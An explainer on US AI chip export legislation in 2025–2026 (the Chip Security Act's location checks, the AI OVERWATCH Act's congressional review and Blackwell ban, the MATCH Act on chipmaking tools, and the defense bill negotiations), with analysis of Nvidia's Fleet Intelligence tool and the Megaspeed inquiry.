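Nvidia has put more weight on security. In August 2025, responding to suggestions that exported chips should have remote off switches, the company said that "kill switches and backdoors" would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Transformer replied that delay-based checks need neither, and the bill requires neither. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This disclaimer does not forbid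 Commerce from using another power to require such things. Software that answers outside messages could also have its own flaws and should be designed carefully, but this is a much smaller worry than a remote off switch.

Foreign buyers may not care about the difference between backdoors and tracking. Transformer reported that Nvidia treats both as the same commercial problem, because either could make overseas customers distrust its chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, partly because of American calls for location checks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

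Supporters reply that tracking could make it easier for honest customers to buy chips. The June text asks Commerce to recommend where it could loosen controls for chips that have security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia, said the firm would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool "by all means" if it helped customers get approval. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also worried that new export rules could slow business with customers who had already passed careful checks. One company's view is limited evidence, but it suggests that buyers will judge tracking partly by what they get in return.

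Rehman, by contrast, objects that the bill is too slow and its inspections too predictable. If Commerce took all the time allowed, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. The bill also calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so a smuggler with enough warning could move chips around beforehand. Rehman acknowledges that Commerce could act before the deadlines. Commerce could also make the inspections random, but the bill does little to force it to do either.

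### What Nvidia can already do

Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on November 12, 2026, that Nvidia representatives had discussed the technical safeguards with him in private and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) and Bot Mutiny both summarized the article and noted that Nvidia had not responded to requests to confirm Foster's account.

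The claim comes from one lawmaker who supports the bill, so it deserves some caution, but it is not very surprising. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". That is close to what Foster remembers, though it is not a promise to meet the bill's requirements. Nvidia had also built a tool that could do some of this checking.

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, presenting it as an optional service that data center operators could install to monitor power use, temperature and errors. Reuters reported that the software could also use signal delay to indicate which country a chip was in, in an article carried by The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia confirmed this capability to Reuters but would not discuss its use against smuggling, according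 to Bot Mutiny.

The software is open source and can read data from a system but not change its settings, which addresses some of Nvidia's own security concerns. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it can also perform attestation, in which the chip signs measurements of its configuration so that Nvidia can confirm the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia does not offer attestation for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

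On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the previously optional Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling. Neoclouds are newer companies that mostly rent out AI computing power. Martin reported that the tool was already monitoring more than 100,000 data center chips and that Nvidia would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The tool assesses whether chips are in authorized places partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

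The requirement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general, though it is still unclear how well they work against people trying to fool them. The requirement is no substitute for the bill, because it covers only one type of customer and Nvidia can drop it at any time. A front company that did not call itself a cloud provider could fall outside it. Without a reporting rule, Nvidia would also have a lot of control over what happens when a chip stops responding.

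Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and prevent the chip from connecting until the license was verified. This seems much closer to a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act.

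## The AI OVERWATCH Act and congressional review of chip sales

The AI OVERWATCH Act covers chip sales to China that the US government has approved, which location checks would do little about. It would give Congress time to object to some of these sales and would ban others.

### The decision to sell the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Ten days later, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act with six Republican cosponsors.

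The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. To qualify, an exporter must:

- show that the sale will not delay any American order, allowing for normal lead times, or divert factory capacity from American users
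- keep shipments of the chip to China and Macau to no more than 50 percent of its shipments to American customers
- confirm that the chips are not for military use and that the buyer screens the people who will use them remotely
- have an independent laboratory in the United States check a sample of the chips before export

The 50 percent cap is fairly loose because it counts all American shipments since the chip first went on sale, so the limit on Chinese sales rises as American customers buy more. A company that had shipped 1.8 million H200s to American customers could send 900,000 to China. Khawam estimated the actual ceiling at just under 900,000, roughly twice the expected output of China's chip factories in 2026.

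The rule also treats some Chinese buyers inconsistently. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for chips going to its data center in Shanghai but still faces a presumption of denial for chips going to one in Malaysia.

### What the committee approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up Mast's bill on January 21, six days after the rule took effect. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would have treated all advanced chips alike. It would have required BIS to send Congress each license application for China or a few other adversaries at least 30 days before approving it. Mast's substitute kept that procedure for chips such as the H200 but required BIS to deny every license for more powerful ones.

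The ban was part of a bipartisan deal, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced his own bill, which would also have banned H200 sales. He said he would have preferred that bill but supported Mast's because it would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years and delay H200 sales.

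The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, despite attacks from conservative influencers in the days before. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no without explaining why at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present. He warned that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator and suggested moving congressional review to the start of the application process so that it would not delay production, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

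Despite the lopsided vote, the committee was divided over the H200. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a nonbinding statement that selling the chip to China endangers national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Most Republicans on the committee were unwilling to declare H200 sales dangerous, though they were willing to let Congress review them.

Mast also presented the bill as consistent with the administration's policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) said the bill would write important security requirements from the H200 rule into law. But the bill would also have canceled every license issued under that rule.

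### Which chips fall in which tier

The boundary between the two tiers depends mostly on total processing performance, the score that also appeared in the GAIN AI Act. It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so the formula multiplies by bit length to make different kinds of arithmetic comparable. If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

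Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations, but the export rules do not count this shortcut.

Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version he drafted in June for the defense bill, has the same two tiers and gives exact limits. BIS would have to notify Congress about a chip with a score of at least 4,800 or memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and about some chips with lower scores but high performance density. It would have to deny licenses for any chip with a score of at least 21,000, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21.

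The tiers work out as follows for three Nvidia chips, using the company's ratings without the shortcut:

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 30 days' notice |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | 30 days' notice |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Mandatory denial |

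The H20 falls just below the thresholds in the processing tests. Its score is 2,368, below the 2,400 at which one test starts, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that another requires. But its memory is nearly three times as fast as the limit, so BIS would still have to notify Congress.

The H200 rule uses the same score of 21,000 as the upper limit for case-by-case review. The ban would therefore apply mostly to chips for which BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses. The ban would still matter because a President can relax that presumption by rule but would need Congress to change the statute.

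Neither limit is a good measure of the total computing power China could buy. By this score, 900,000 H200s would match about 396,000 B200s. The buyer would need more electricity and networking equipment to use the H200s, and they might work less well together, but many H200s can partly substitute for fewer Blackwell chips.

### Redesigned chips and existing licenses

Nvidia has twice responded to export controls by designing a chip that fell just within the new limits. The bill is meant to prevent this by applying stricter limits to newer products. For any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, BIS would have to deny licenses starting at a score of 4,800 instead of 21,000, or at a lower score if the chip was dense enough. BIS could still license the H200 after notifying Congress, but it would have to refuse a new chip with a score of 15,000.

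Khawam's claim that companies could not design future chips around these rules is slightly too strong, at least for the June text, because that text's limits for new chips leave out memory speed. Nvidia could design another chip like the H20, with modest processing power and very fast memory, that would face only the 30-day notice. Such a chip could still be quite useful for running AI models, which often depends more on memory speed than training does.

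The bill would also cancel existing licenses for sales of these chips to China and other countries of concern. Until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", BIS would have to deny new applications within one business day. The June text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could shorten the freeze by writing it quickly or prolong it by not writing it at all.

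The reported two-year ban on Blackwell sales is also tied to the strategy, because BIS could not change the technical limits for 24 months after the administration submitted it. The ban would not expire automatically after that, but BIS could change the limits if a committee of several agencies approved and the change did not harm national security. BIS would have to consult Congress 30 days in advance. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that this minimum period was 18 months in the version headed for the defense bill in December 2026.

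Like the revised GAIN AI Act, the bill would let "trusted" American cloud companies send chips to their own data centers in most countries without the usual licenses. It would also set limits similar to that act's on who controls the chips and how many go abroad. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of a trusted company. The company would have to screen its customers and complete annual audits or attestations.

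The exemption partly addresses the complaint that export controls push other countries toward Chinese suppliers. It would be less useful to a foreign company that wanted to own its chips, although BIS would have to consider extending the program to some allied countries.

### Could Congress stop a sale?

Mast modeled the review on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which requires the executive branch to notify Congress before approving major weapons sales. For sales to most countries, Congress then has 30 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. A joint resolution works like a bill, so the President can veto it. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under this law, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale.

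Suppose BIS wants to approve the sale of 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. It sends the application to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, and both chambers vote to stop the sale. The President, whose administration wants the sale, vetoes the resolution. If every member votes, overriding the veto takes:

- two-thirds of 435 representatives, or 290
- two-thirds of 100 senators, or 67

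The President therefore needs only 146 representatives or 34 senators to sustain a veto and let the sale proceed. Even if all 47 senators in the current Democratic caucus voted to override, 20 Republicans would have to join them.

The timing would make blocking a license even harder. Under the June text, a resolution would stop the license only if it became law within 30 days of the notice. If the notice were sent in summer, BIS would have to wait 60 days before approving the license, but the deadline for the resolution would still be 30 days. The President's ten days to consider a veto could leave both chambers less than three weeks to pass the resolution and then override the veto. Congress could pass a separate law later, but the chips might already be in China by then.

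The original House bill would have made this a little easier. It gave the resolution priority in the House and used the Senate's procedure for arms sales, which lets supporters force a vote without first getting 60 votes to end debate. The June text has neither provision.

On April 30, Senators Banks and Warren, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, introduced a companion bill that drops the joint resolution. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the same technical limits and the 30-day wait, but Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to block a license.

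BIS expected the H200 rule to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. If it wanted to approve them all, the committees would receive roughly two notices a week. Most members would probably look closely only at the largest sales or the most controversial buyers.

Mandatory denial avoids all of these problems. Congress would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote to enact the ban, but only once. After that, any President who wanted to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China would need a new law, or would have to wait and try to change the technical limits.

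### Why notice might still matter

Congress influences arms sales mostly before the formal notice arrives. The State Department usually tells the responsible committees about a planned sale privately, 20 to 40 days before the notice. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings and raise concerns about the buyer. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a hold on the sale, the department generally does not send the notice until the two have settled the dispute.

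No law requires the State Department to respect a hold. It usually does, to avoid a public fight that could embarrass the foreign buyer and because ignoring Congress too often could lead to stricter laws. But in February 2025, the Trump administration bypassed a hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

The OVERWATCH Act does not set up informal notice or holds for chips. Khawam argued that trying to require them could be counterproductive, because the arms-sales system depends on voluntary cooperation. He also doubted that the administration would cooperate in the same way on chips, since the bill is meant to constrain a policy the administration supports. That seems right for the H200, though a future administration with more doubts about selling to China might welcome an early warning that Congress would object.

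Even without holds, the bill would give the committees details of who was buying the chips, how many, and on what conditions, which they do not routinely get now. The notice would go to the committees rather than directly to the public, but under the June text a resolution of disapproval could name the buyer and the quantity. A company might drop a sale that looked bad in public, and the administration might prefer not to defend such a sale.

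The certifications could be a bigger obstacle than the threat of a resolution. Under the June text, BIS would have to certify that the government had no information indicating that the buyer supported China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly. That would be hard to certify honestly for Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm America's lead in installed computing power, and almost any large sale might narrow that lead. Read strictly, these requirements could make the lower tier nearly a ban as well.

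BIS would be checking its own policy. The June text sets no consequence for a false or badly reasoned certification, so an agency that wanted to approve the sale might interpret the requirements loosely. The committees would get the underlying analysis and any separate assessment from the Director of National Intelligence, which would at least help them notice a weak argument.

### The constitutional objection

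Some opponents argue that the bill would intrude on the President's constitutional authority over foreign affairs. The counterargument is that presidents control chip exports mainly under power Congress has delegated to them, so Congress can attach conditions to that power or take some of it back.

The bill would let Congress block a sale by joint resolution, which the President can veto. The veto matters because since 1983 the Supreme Court has not allowed Congress to overturn executive decisions through a vote that bypasses the President. No court has struck down the similar procedure for arms sales on constitutional grounds.

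The ban also has precedent. In the defense act for fiscal 1999, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department because of concerns about technology transfers to China. The Arms Export Control Act forbids weapons exports to state sponsors of terrorism, though the President can waive that prohibition for essential national security reasons.

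The OVERWATCH Act has no such waiver for its strongest tier. Khawam defended the omission, arguing that it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require selling advanced AI chips to China or Iran. But he worried that a ban might outlast the reasons for it, and suggested that a review process could adapt better. The constitutional case against the bill looks weak, so it is more useful to ask whether selling the chips is a good idea.

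### Sacks and McGuire on selling to China

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wanted Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. He argued that this would preserve American leverage, while strict controls would give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market and cost American companies revenue. He also endorsed a social media post claiming the bill would limit the President's ability to compete with China. Mast answered that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s, but said "I advise the opposite", according to Roll Call.

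Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued for banning all AI chip exports to China. He thought the H200 rule would help Chinese AI companies catch up and would not keep the chips from the Chinese military. The rule's conditions require American officials to know who is using a chip in China, even when the user may be connecting over the internet. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that the conditions would be difficult to verify and that buyers could redirect the chips.

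A ban would also be hard to enforce, as the Super Micro allegations suggest, but it would be simpler. If no H200 can legally be in China, finding one there is evidence of a violation. Once hundreds of thousands are there legally, an inspector has to determine which chips are legal and how they are being used. Legal sales would make the location checks in the Chip Security Act less useful for the same reason.

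The case for selling depends partly on what Chinese companies would do without American chips. If they would buy the same amount of computing power from Huawei, American sales would take business from a rival without adding much to China's AI capacity. But Khawam described a severe shortage of Chinese-made chips. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an imported H200 probably adds to a Chinese data center's capacity rather than replacing a Huawei chip.

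China's behavior has complicated the argument. By mid-January, Sacks was saying that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Beijing told large technology companies to pause their orders, then gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to also buy Chinese chips. That looks like an attempt to get American chips without becoming dependent on them.

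Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media that imports were meant to help China catch up and would not weaken its determination to develop its own technology. An industry official has reasons to say this even if it is false, but his statement is consistent with the purchasing rules. It is evidence that H200 sales would not keep China dependent for long, though they could still earn American companies a lot of money in the meantime.

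Before sales could resume, the bill would require the government to produce a strategy that determines whether China would slow its own chip development if it had access to American chips. But the Commerce Department would lead the work, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had already said in the bureau's announcement of the January rule that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology.

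## Chip measures in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

A senior House Republican released the final text of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on December 8, 2026. It contains versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. By that day neither chamber had voted on the text, so none of the three was law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days.

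That is already further than the GAIN AI Act got, although the Senate passed GAIN and apparently never voted on the three 2026 measures.

### From July to December

By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills. No member went on record against the Chip Security Act. A letter described by American Compass, a conservative think tank, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while other accounts say the committee used a voice vote. The letter urged Congress to keep all three measures in the final defense bill.

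The senators managing the defense bill put the measures in their manager's amendment that month. As a concession, they had already shortened the proposed ban on selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China from two years to 18 months, according to the July 15 news item posted by Senator Jim Banks' office.

The amendment then stalled when Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill over the Iran war, though several of them supported the chip measures. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, took the same position on the House bill. Lee reported that Smith argued that supporting "anything in the defense area" amounted to supporting the war.

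The House narrowly passed its version of the defense bill on July 22. Mast and Huizenga had drafted amendments in June to add their chip bills to it, but only the Senate's package combined all three measures. The House vote did not settle what would happen to that package.

The Senate still seems not to have passed its version of the bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The comparison would presumably have used a Senate-passed version if there had been one.

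House and Senate leaders therefore settled the matter in negotiations. By December 3, they had agreed to include the three measures and needed only the approval of Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate. Faisal reported that Scott approved them that day.

Both chambers still have to pass the same text. If all 53 Senate Republicans vote to end debate, they need seven more votes from the Democratic caucus. Some Democrats have a reason to help, since Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, backs all three chip measures. But senators can't vote for those measures without voting for the whole bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long.

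It is also uncertain whether President Trump will sign the defense bill. Lee reported in July that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification bill. House Republicans had arranged to attach that act to the defense bill. The December text from the House has no division named for the act, though the last division, titled "Other Matters", could include it.

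Trump may not carry out that threat, and the defense bill could also become law without his signature. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the bill would have to reach him by about December 22 for the ten-day period for signing or vetoing it to end before then.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, many of which need specialized machines. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Other machines coat the wafer, etch material away or add new layers. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron is a major maker of coating and etching machines.

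The MATCH Act is meant to close a gap in US export controls. The US can forbid American toolmakers to sell to China, but it doesn't set Dutch or Japanese export law. If those governments allow sales that the US forbids, Chinese factories can buy similar machines from ASML or Tokyo Electron, so American toolmakers lose business while China loses little.

It would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls, according to Faisal. If Trump signed the bill on December 18, the date he signed the previous year's, and the period began then, they would have until May 17, 2027.

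The allies would be under pressure because foreign chipmaking machines often depend on American technology. Chris McGuire, who has argued for ending all AI chip exports to China, said the final text would require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical tools, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. For example, ASML gets light sources for its lithography machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. A Dutch export license would be of little use to ASML if American law barred it from shipping machines with those light sources.

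The Dutch and Japanese governments would probably keep more control over their own companies' licenses if they acted within the 150-day deadline. Refusing might not prevent limits, because Washington could restrict the same sales itself.

McGuire described the tools as ones that companies can currently export to China, so they don't include ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and have never been shipped there by the company. Among ASML's products, the measure probably matters most for the older deep-ultraviolet machines. Chinese chipmakers have used these to make fairly advanced chips by printing the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and produces more defects.

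According to Michael Baumgartner, a Republican who represents part of Washington State in the House, the MATCH Act would stop China from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines. Existing controls already do that for lithography, and the act would extend them to machines a generation or more behind.

### What ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose

ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. Only part of that revenue is at risk, because the act doesn't cover all tools. If restricted machines and their maintenance made up half of ASML's Chinese business, for example, losing that half would cost the company about 10 percent of its total revenue.

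The effect on Tokyo Electron is harder to estimate. Chinese companies already make competitive etching machines, so Chinese factories could replace some of Tokyo Electron's products more easily than ASML's. A broad ban on etching tools might cost the Japanese company a lot of sales without slowing China much. The act would be more effective if it focused on machines that no Chinese supplier can match.

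Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the act, said it would target "chokepoint" technologies controlled by the United States and its allies. The group worries that without the act, China could build enough chip factories to make the controls on American chips pointless.

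David Sacks has argued that strict chip controls would give the Chinese market to Huawei. Huawei can take that market only if Chinese factories can make enough chips for it, and those factories need chipmaking equipment. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is therefore easier to defend when combined with limits on that equipment.

Negotiators conceded more on servicing. The act originally would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Faisal reported that the softened version would allow them to do so with US permission.

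This is probably a bigger concession than it sounds, because a ban on servicing would affect the machines already in China's factories, which a ban on sales does not. Lithography machines need spare parts, recalibration and software fixes, and a factory that could not get them from ASML would make fewer usable chips over time. Chinese engineers could do some of this work themselves, but probably not all of it.

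The concession's value depends on how American officials review the requests. Under a presumption of denial, the permission requirement would have nearly the same effect as the original ban. Under case-by-case review, ASML might keep most of its service business, and a later administration could tighten or loosen the policy without going back to Congress.

Reasonable arguments support the softer rule. The same machines can make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and allied governments may cooperate more readily if their companies can honor existing service contracts. ASML's engineers may also see how a factory is using the machines while servicing them. But each repair helps sustain the production that the act is supposed to limit.

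Beijing has objected to the whole package. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its criticism in July, soon after news of the Senate amendment. A more serious worry for Washington is that foreign toolmakers might try to remove American parts from their products to escape US rules. That would be very difficult for ASML in the short run, but a long ban would give it and other toolmakers a stronger reason to try.

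### What is left of the chip provisions

The table compares the December text, as described by Faisal and by Shepardson and Freifeld, with the earlier House or original versions.

| Provision | Earlier version | December 8 text |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Blackwell-class sales to China (AI OVERWATCH) | At least two years | At least 18 months |
| Congressional review of licenses for other advanced chips (AI OVERWATCH) | 30 days | 30 days |
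| Remote access to chips | Trusted American cloud companies would screen their customers | Commerce must require licenses |
| Tracking of exported chips (Chip Security) | Reliable checks that nobody has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Servicing restricted machines in China (MATCH) | Forbidden | Allowed with US permission |

The ban's start date may matter more than its reduction to 18 months. In the June House text, the two-year period began only once the administration had submitted its strategy for AI competition with China. If the 18 months started when Trump signed the bill in mid-December, the minimum period would end in June 2028. If they started when the administration submitted its strategy, and it did so in June 2027, the period would end in December 2028, about as late as a two-year ban that started at signing.

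By either date, Blackwell would no longer be Nvidia's newest generation, since its successor, Vera Rubin, already exists. Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China when it was one generation behind, and a future administration could make the same argument for Blackwell as soon as the law allowed. Until then, however, the ban would also keep newer chips at least as powerful as Blackwell out of China.

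The review of less advanced chips seems to have kept its 30-day window. In July, Senator Jim Banks' office said the Commerce Department would also have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity or help unauthorized people use the chips remotely. The department could not give blanket approval for exports. The letter described by American Compass also lists conditions on military benefit and American computing capacity, similar to those in the June House text.

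Congress might have few sales to review at first because, according to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under its licenses. If sales resumed, opponents would need enough votes to override a veto to block a license.

The December version of the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so negotiators appear to have kept the June draft's flexible approach.

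#### Renting chips instead of buying them

The most important addition is probably the rule on remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported. It would direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for using AI chips over the internet. The rule targets Chinese AI companies that rent computing power in other countries.

A Chinese AI company could rent 1,000 Blackwell chips from a Malaysian cloud provider. The ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would not prevent this because the chips would stay in Malaysia, where they would also pass a location check. A licensing rule would let Commerce block the rental.

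The rule would be hard to enforce. The Chinese company could sign up through a Singapore subsidiary or a reseller, and the Malaysian provider might see only an ordinary corporate customer. To apply the rule, the provider would need to know who ultimately controls that customer and whether the customer is passing on access to someone else.

Location tracking would help little with that, but officials could still use it to identify foreign data centers with large numbers of advanced chips, and then examine those centers' customers more closely. The tracking and remote-access provisions may therefore work better together than separately.

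### Why the measures survived this time

The package already had considerable support before the Megaspeed affair drew much closer scrutiny of Nvidia in the fall of 2026. The Super Micro case had made the Chip Security Act more urgent in March, and all three measures were in the Senate package by July.

Committee approval also helped the sponsors. In 2025 the chip industry could complain that GAIN had skipped the usual review, but now House Foreign Affairs had examined each measure and amended at least two. With Scott's approval in the Senate as well, opponents could no longer argue that the measures had bypassed the responsible committees, and there was one fewer powerful chair who might remove them.

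#### The Megaspeed inquiry

US officials have accused a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a personal relationship with the former executive. China denies the accusation and called claims of a spying operation against Huang "groundless speculation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Jensen Huang Questioned for Nearly 12 Hours Behind Closed Doors* (2026). Huang has denied wrongdoing and told Congress that he did not share sensitive information.

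Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on December 1. Their Republican leaders were dissatisfied afterward. Mast, who chairs Foreign Affairs and sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, accused Huang of "wilful blindness". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) said that Huang could not recall or did not know how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it.

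Huang's critics wrote this summary and chose which answers to publish. The head of a company as large as Nvidia might honestly not remember one customer's orders, and forgetting them does not show that anyone smuggled chips. Still, the committee says Huang had 27 days to prepare, and he could have expected lawmakers to ask about Megaspeed.

John Moolenaar, who leads the House committee on China, focused on why the sales had ended. According to Moolenaar, Huang said he had at some point learned that Megaspeed was on an internal list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. Moolenaar did not find this credible, given how much Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and Huang's relationship with the former executive.

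If Moolenaar described the list correctly, it is evidence for both sides. It suggests that Nvidia could cut off customers it distrusted and had done so. But Nvidia decided when to cut them off and whom to tell, which is a good argument for the reporting rule that the Chip Security Act's sponsors weakened in June.

Banks raised GAIN again during Huang's public testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and that Huang now claimed to support it. Huang answered that he did not recall the comment.

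Scott had approved the package shortly before he opened that hearing, so Huang's testimony there could not have persuaded him, though the weeks of scrutiny beforehand may have. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the measures gained momentum after the Megaspeed revelations, which fits the order of events. The affair probably did more to make the measures hard to drop quietly than to win them new supporters. In 2025 negotiators could remove GAIN without much public attention, but in December 2026 they would have been removing chip controls during a week of hearings about chips reaching China.

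The inquiry was also continuing as the House prepared to vote. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear for classified hearing with House Intelligence Committee* (2026) reported plans for another hearing, which Shepardson and Freifeld said would take place on December 10.

#### The White House and Nvidia's reduced stake

The White House may have mattered more than Megaspeed. In 2025, its officials called lawmakers and asked them to oppose GAIN. As of mid-July 2026, the administration had not taken a public position on the three new bills, according to the news item posted by Banks' office. Neither Faisal nor Shepardson and Freifeld described a White House campaign against the package in December, though officials could have objected in private.

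The sponsors had made the package easier for Trump to accept. Banks presented the Blackwell ban as an extension of the President's own policy, and the package still allowed H200 exports to China after review. That description was generous, since the ban would bind Trump in a way his own policy does not. But it let the administration accept the measure without admitting that its H200 decision had been a mistake.

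Nvidia also had less business at stake in China than it had once hoped for. In 2025 Huang had described China as a possible $50 billion market. By December 2026 the company was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it had made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. A year at that pace would bring in less than a fifth of $50 billion, and the Blackwell ban would not affect those sales. ASML, by contrast, still earned a substantial part of its revenue in China, and negotiators made one of their main concessions on the servicing rule, which Faisal said mattered most to ASML.

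## The Hawley–Blumenthal licensing framework and evaluation bill

The chip measures in the defense bill put no safety duties on the American companies that build AI models. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a federal license for AI developers and limits on sending AI hardware to China. The two led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The bill they introduced two years later is much narrower. It would require developers to take part in government testing, and it was still in committee in September 2026.

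### The 2023 framework

Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework as one page of principles. It mainly proposed an independent oversight body to license companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A company would have to register information about its models and have programs for managing risks, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

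The framework does not specify whether each new model would need its own license. A company license would work somewhat like a bank charter, allowing the holder to release new models as long as it kept following the rules, while a license for each model would be closer to drug approval. The framework mentions "companies seeking licenses", which suggests company licenses, but a bill would have had to choose. It would also have had to define "sophisticated", since the framework has no compute threshold.

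The other four parts of the plan were just as broad:

- **Liability:** People could sue AI companies for harm. Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post, would not protect AI companies.
- **Export controls:** The government would limit transfers of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights.
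- **Transparency:** Developers would disclose information about their models' training data, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would keep a public database that included serious incidents.
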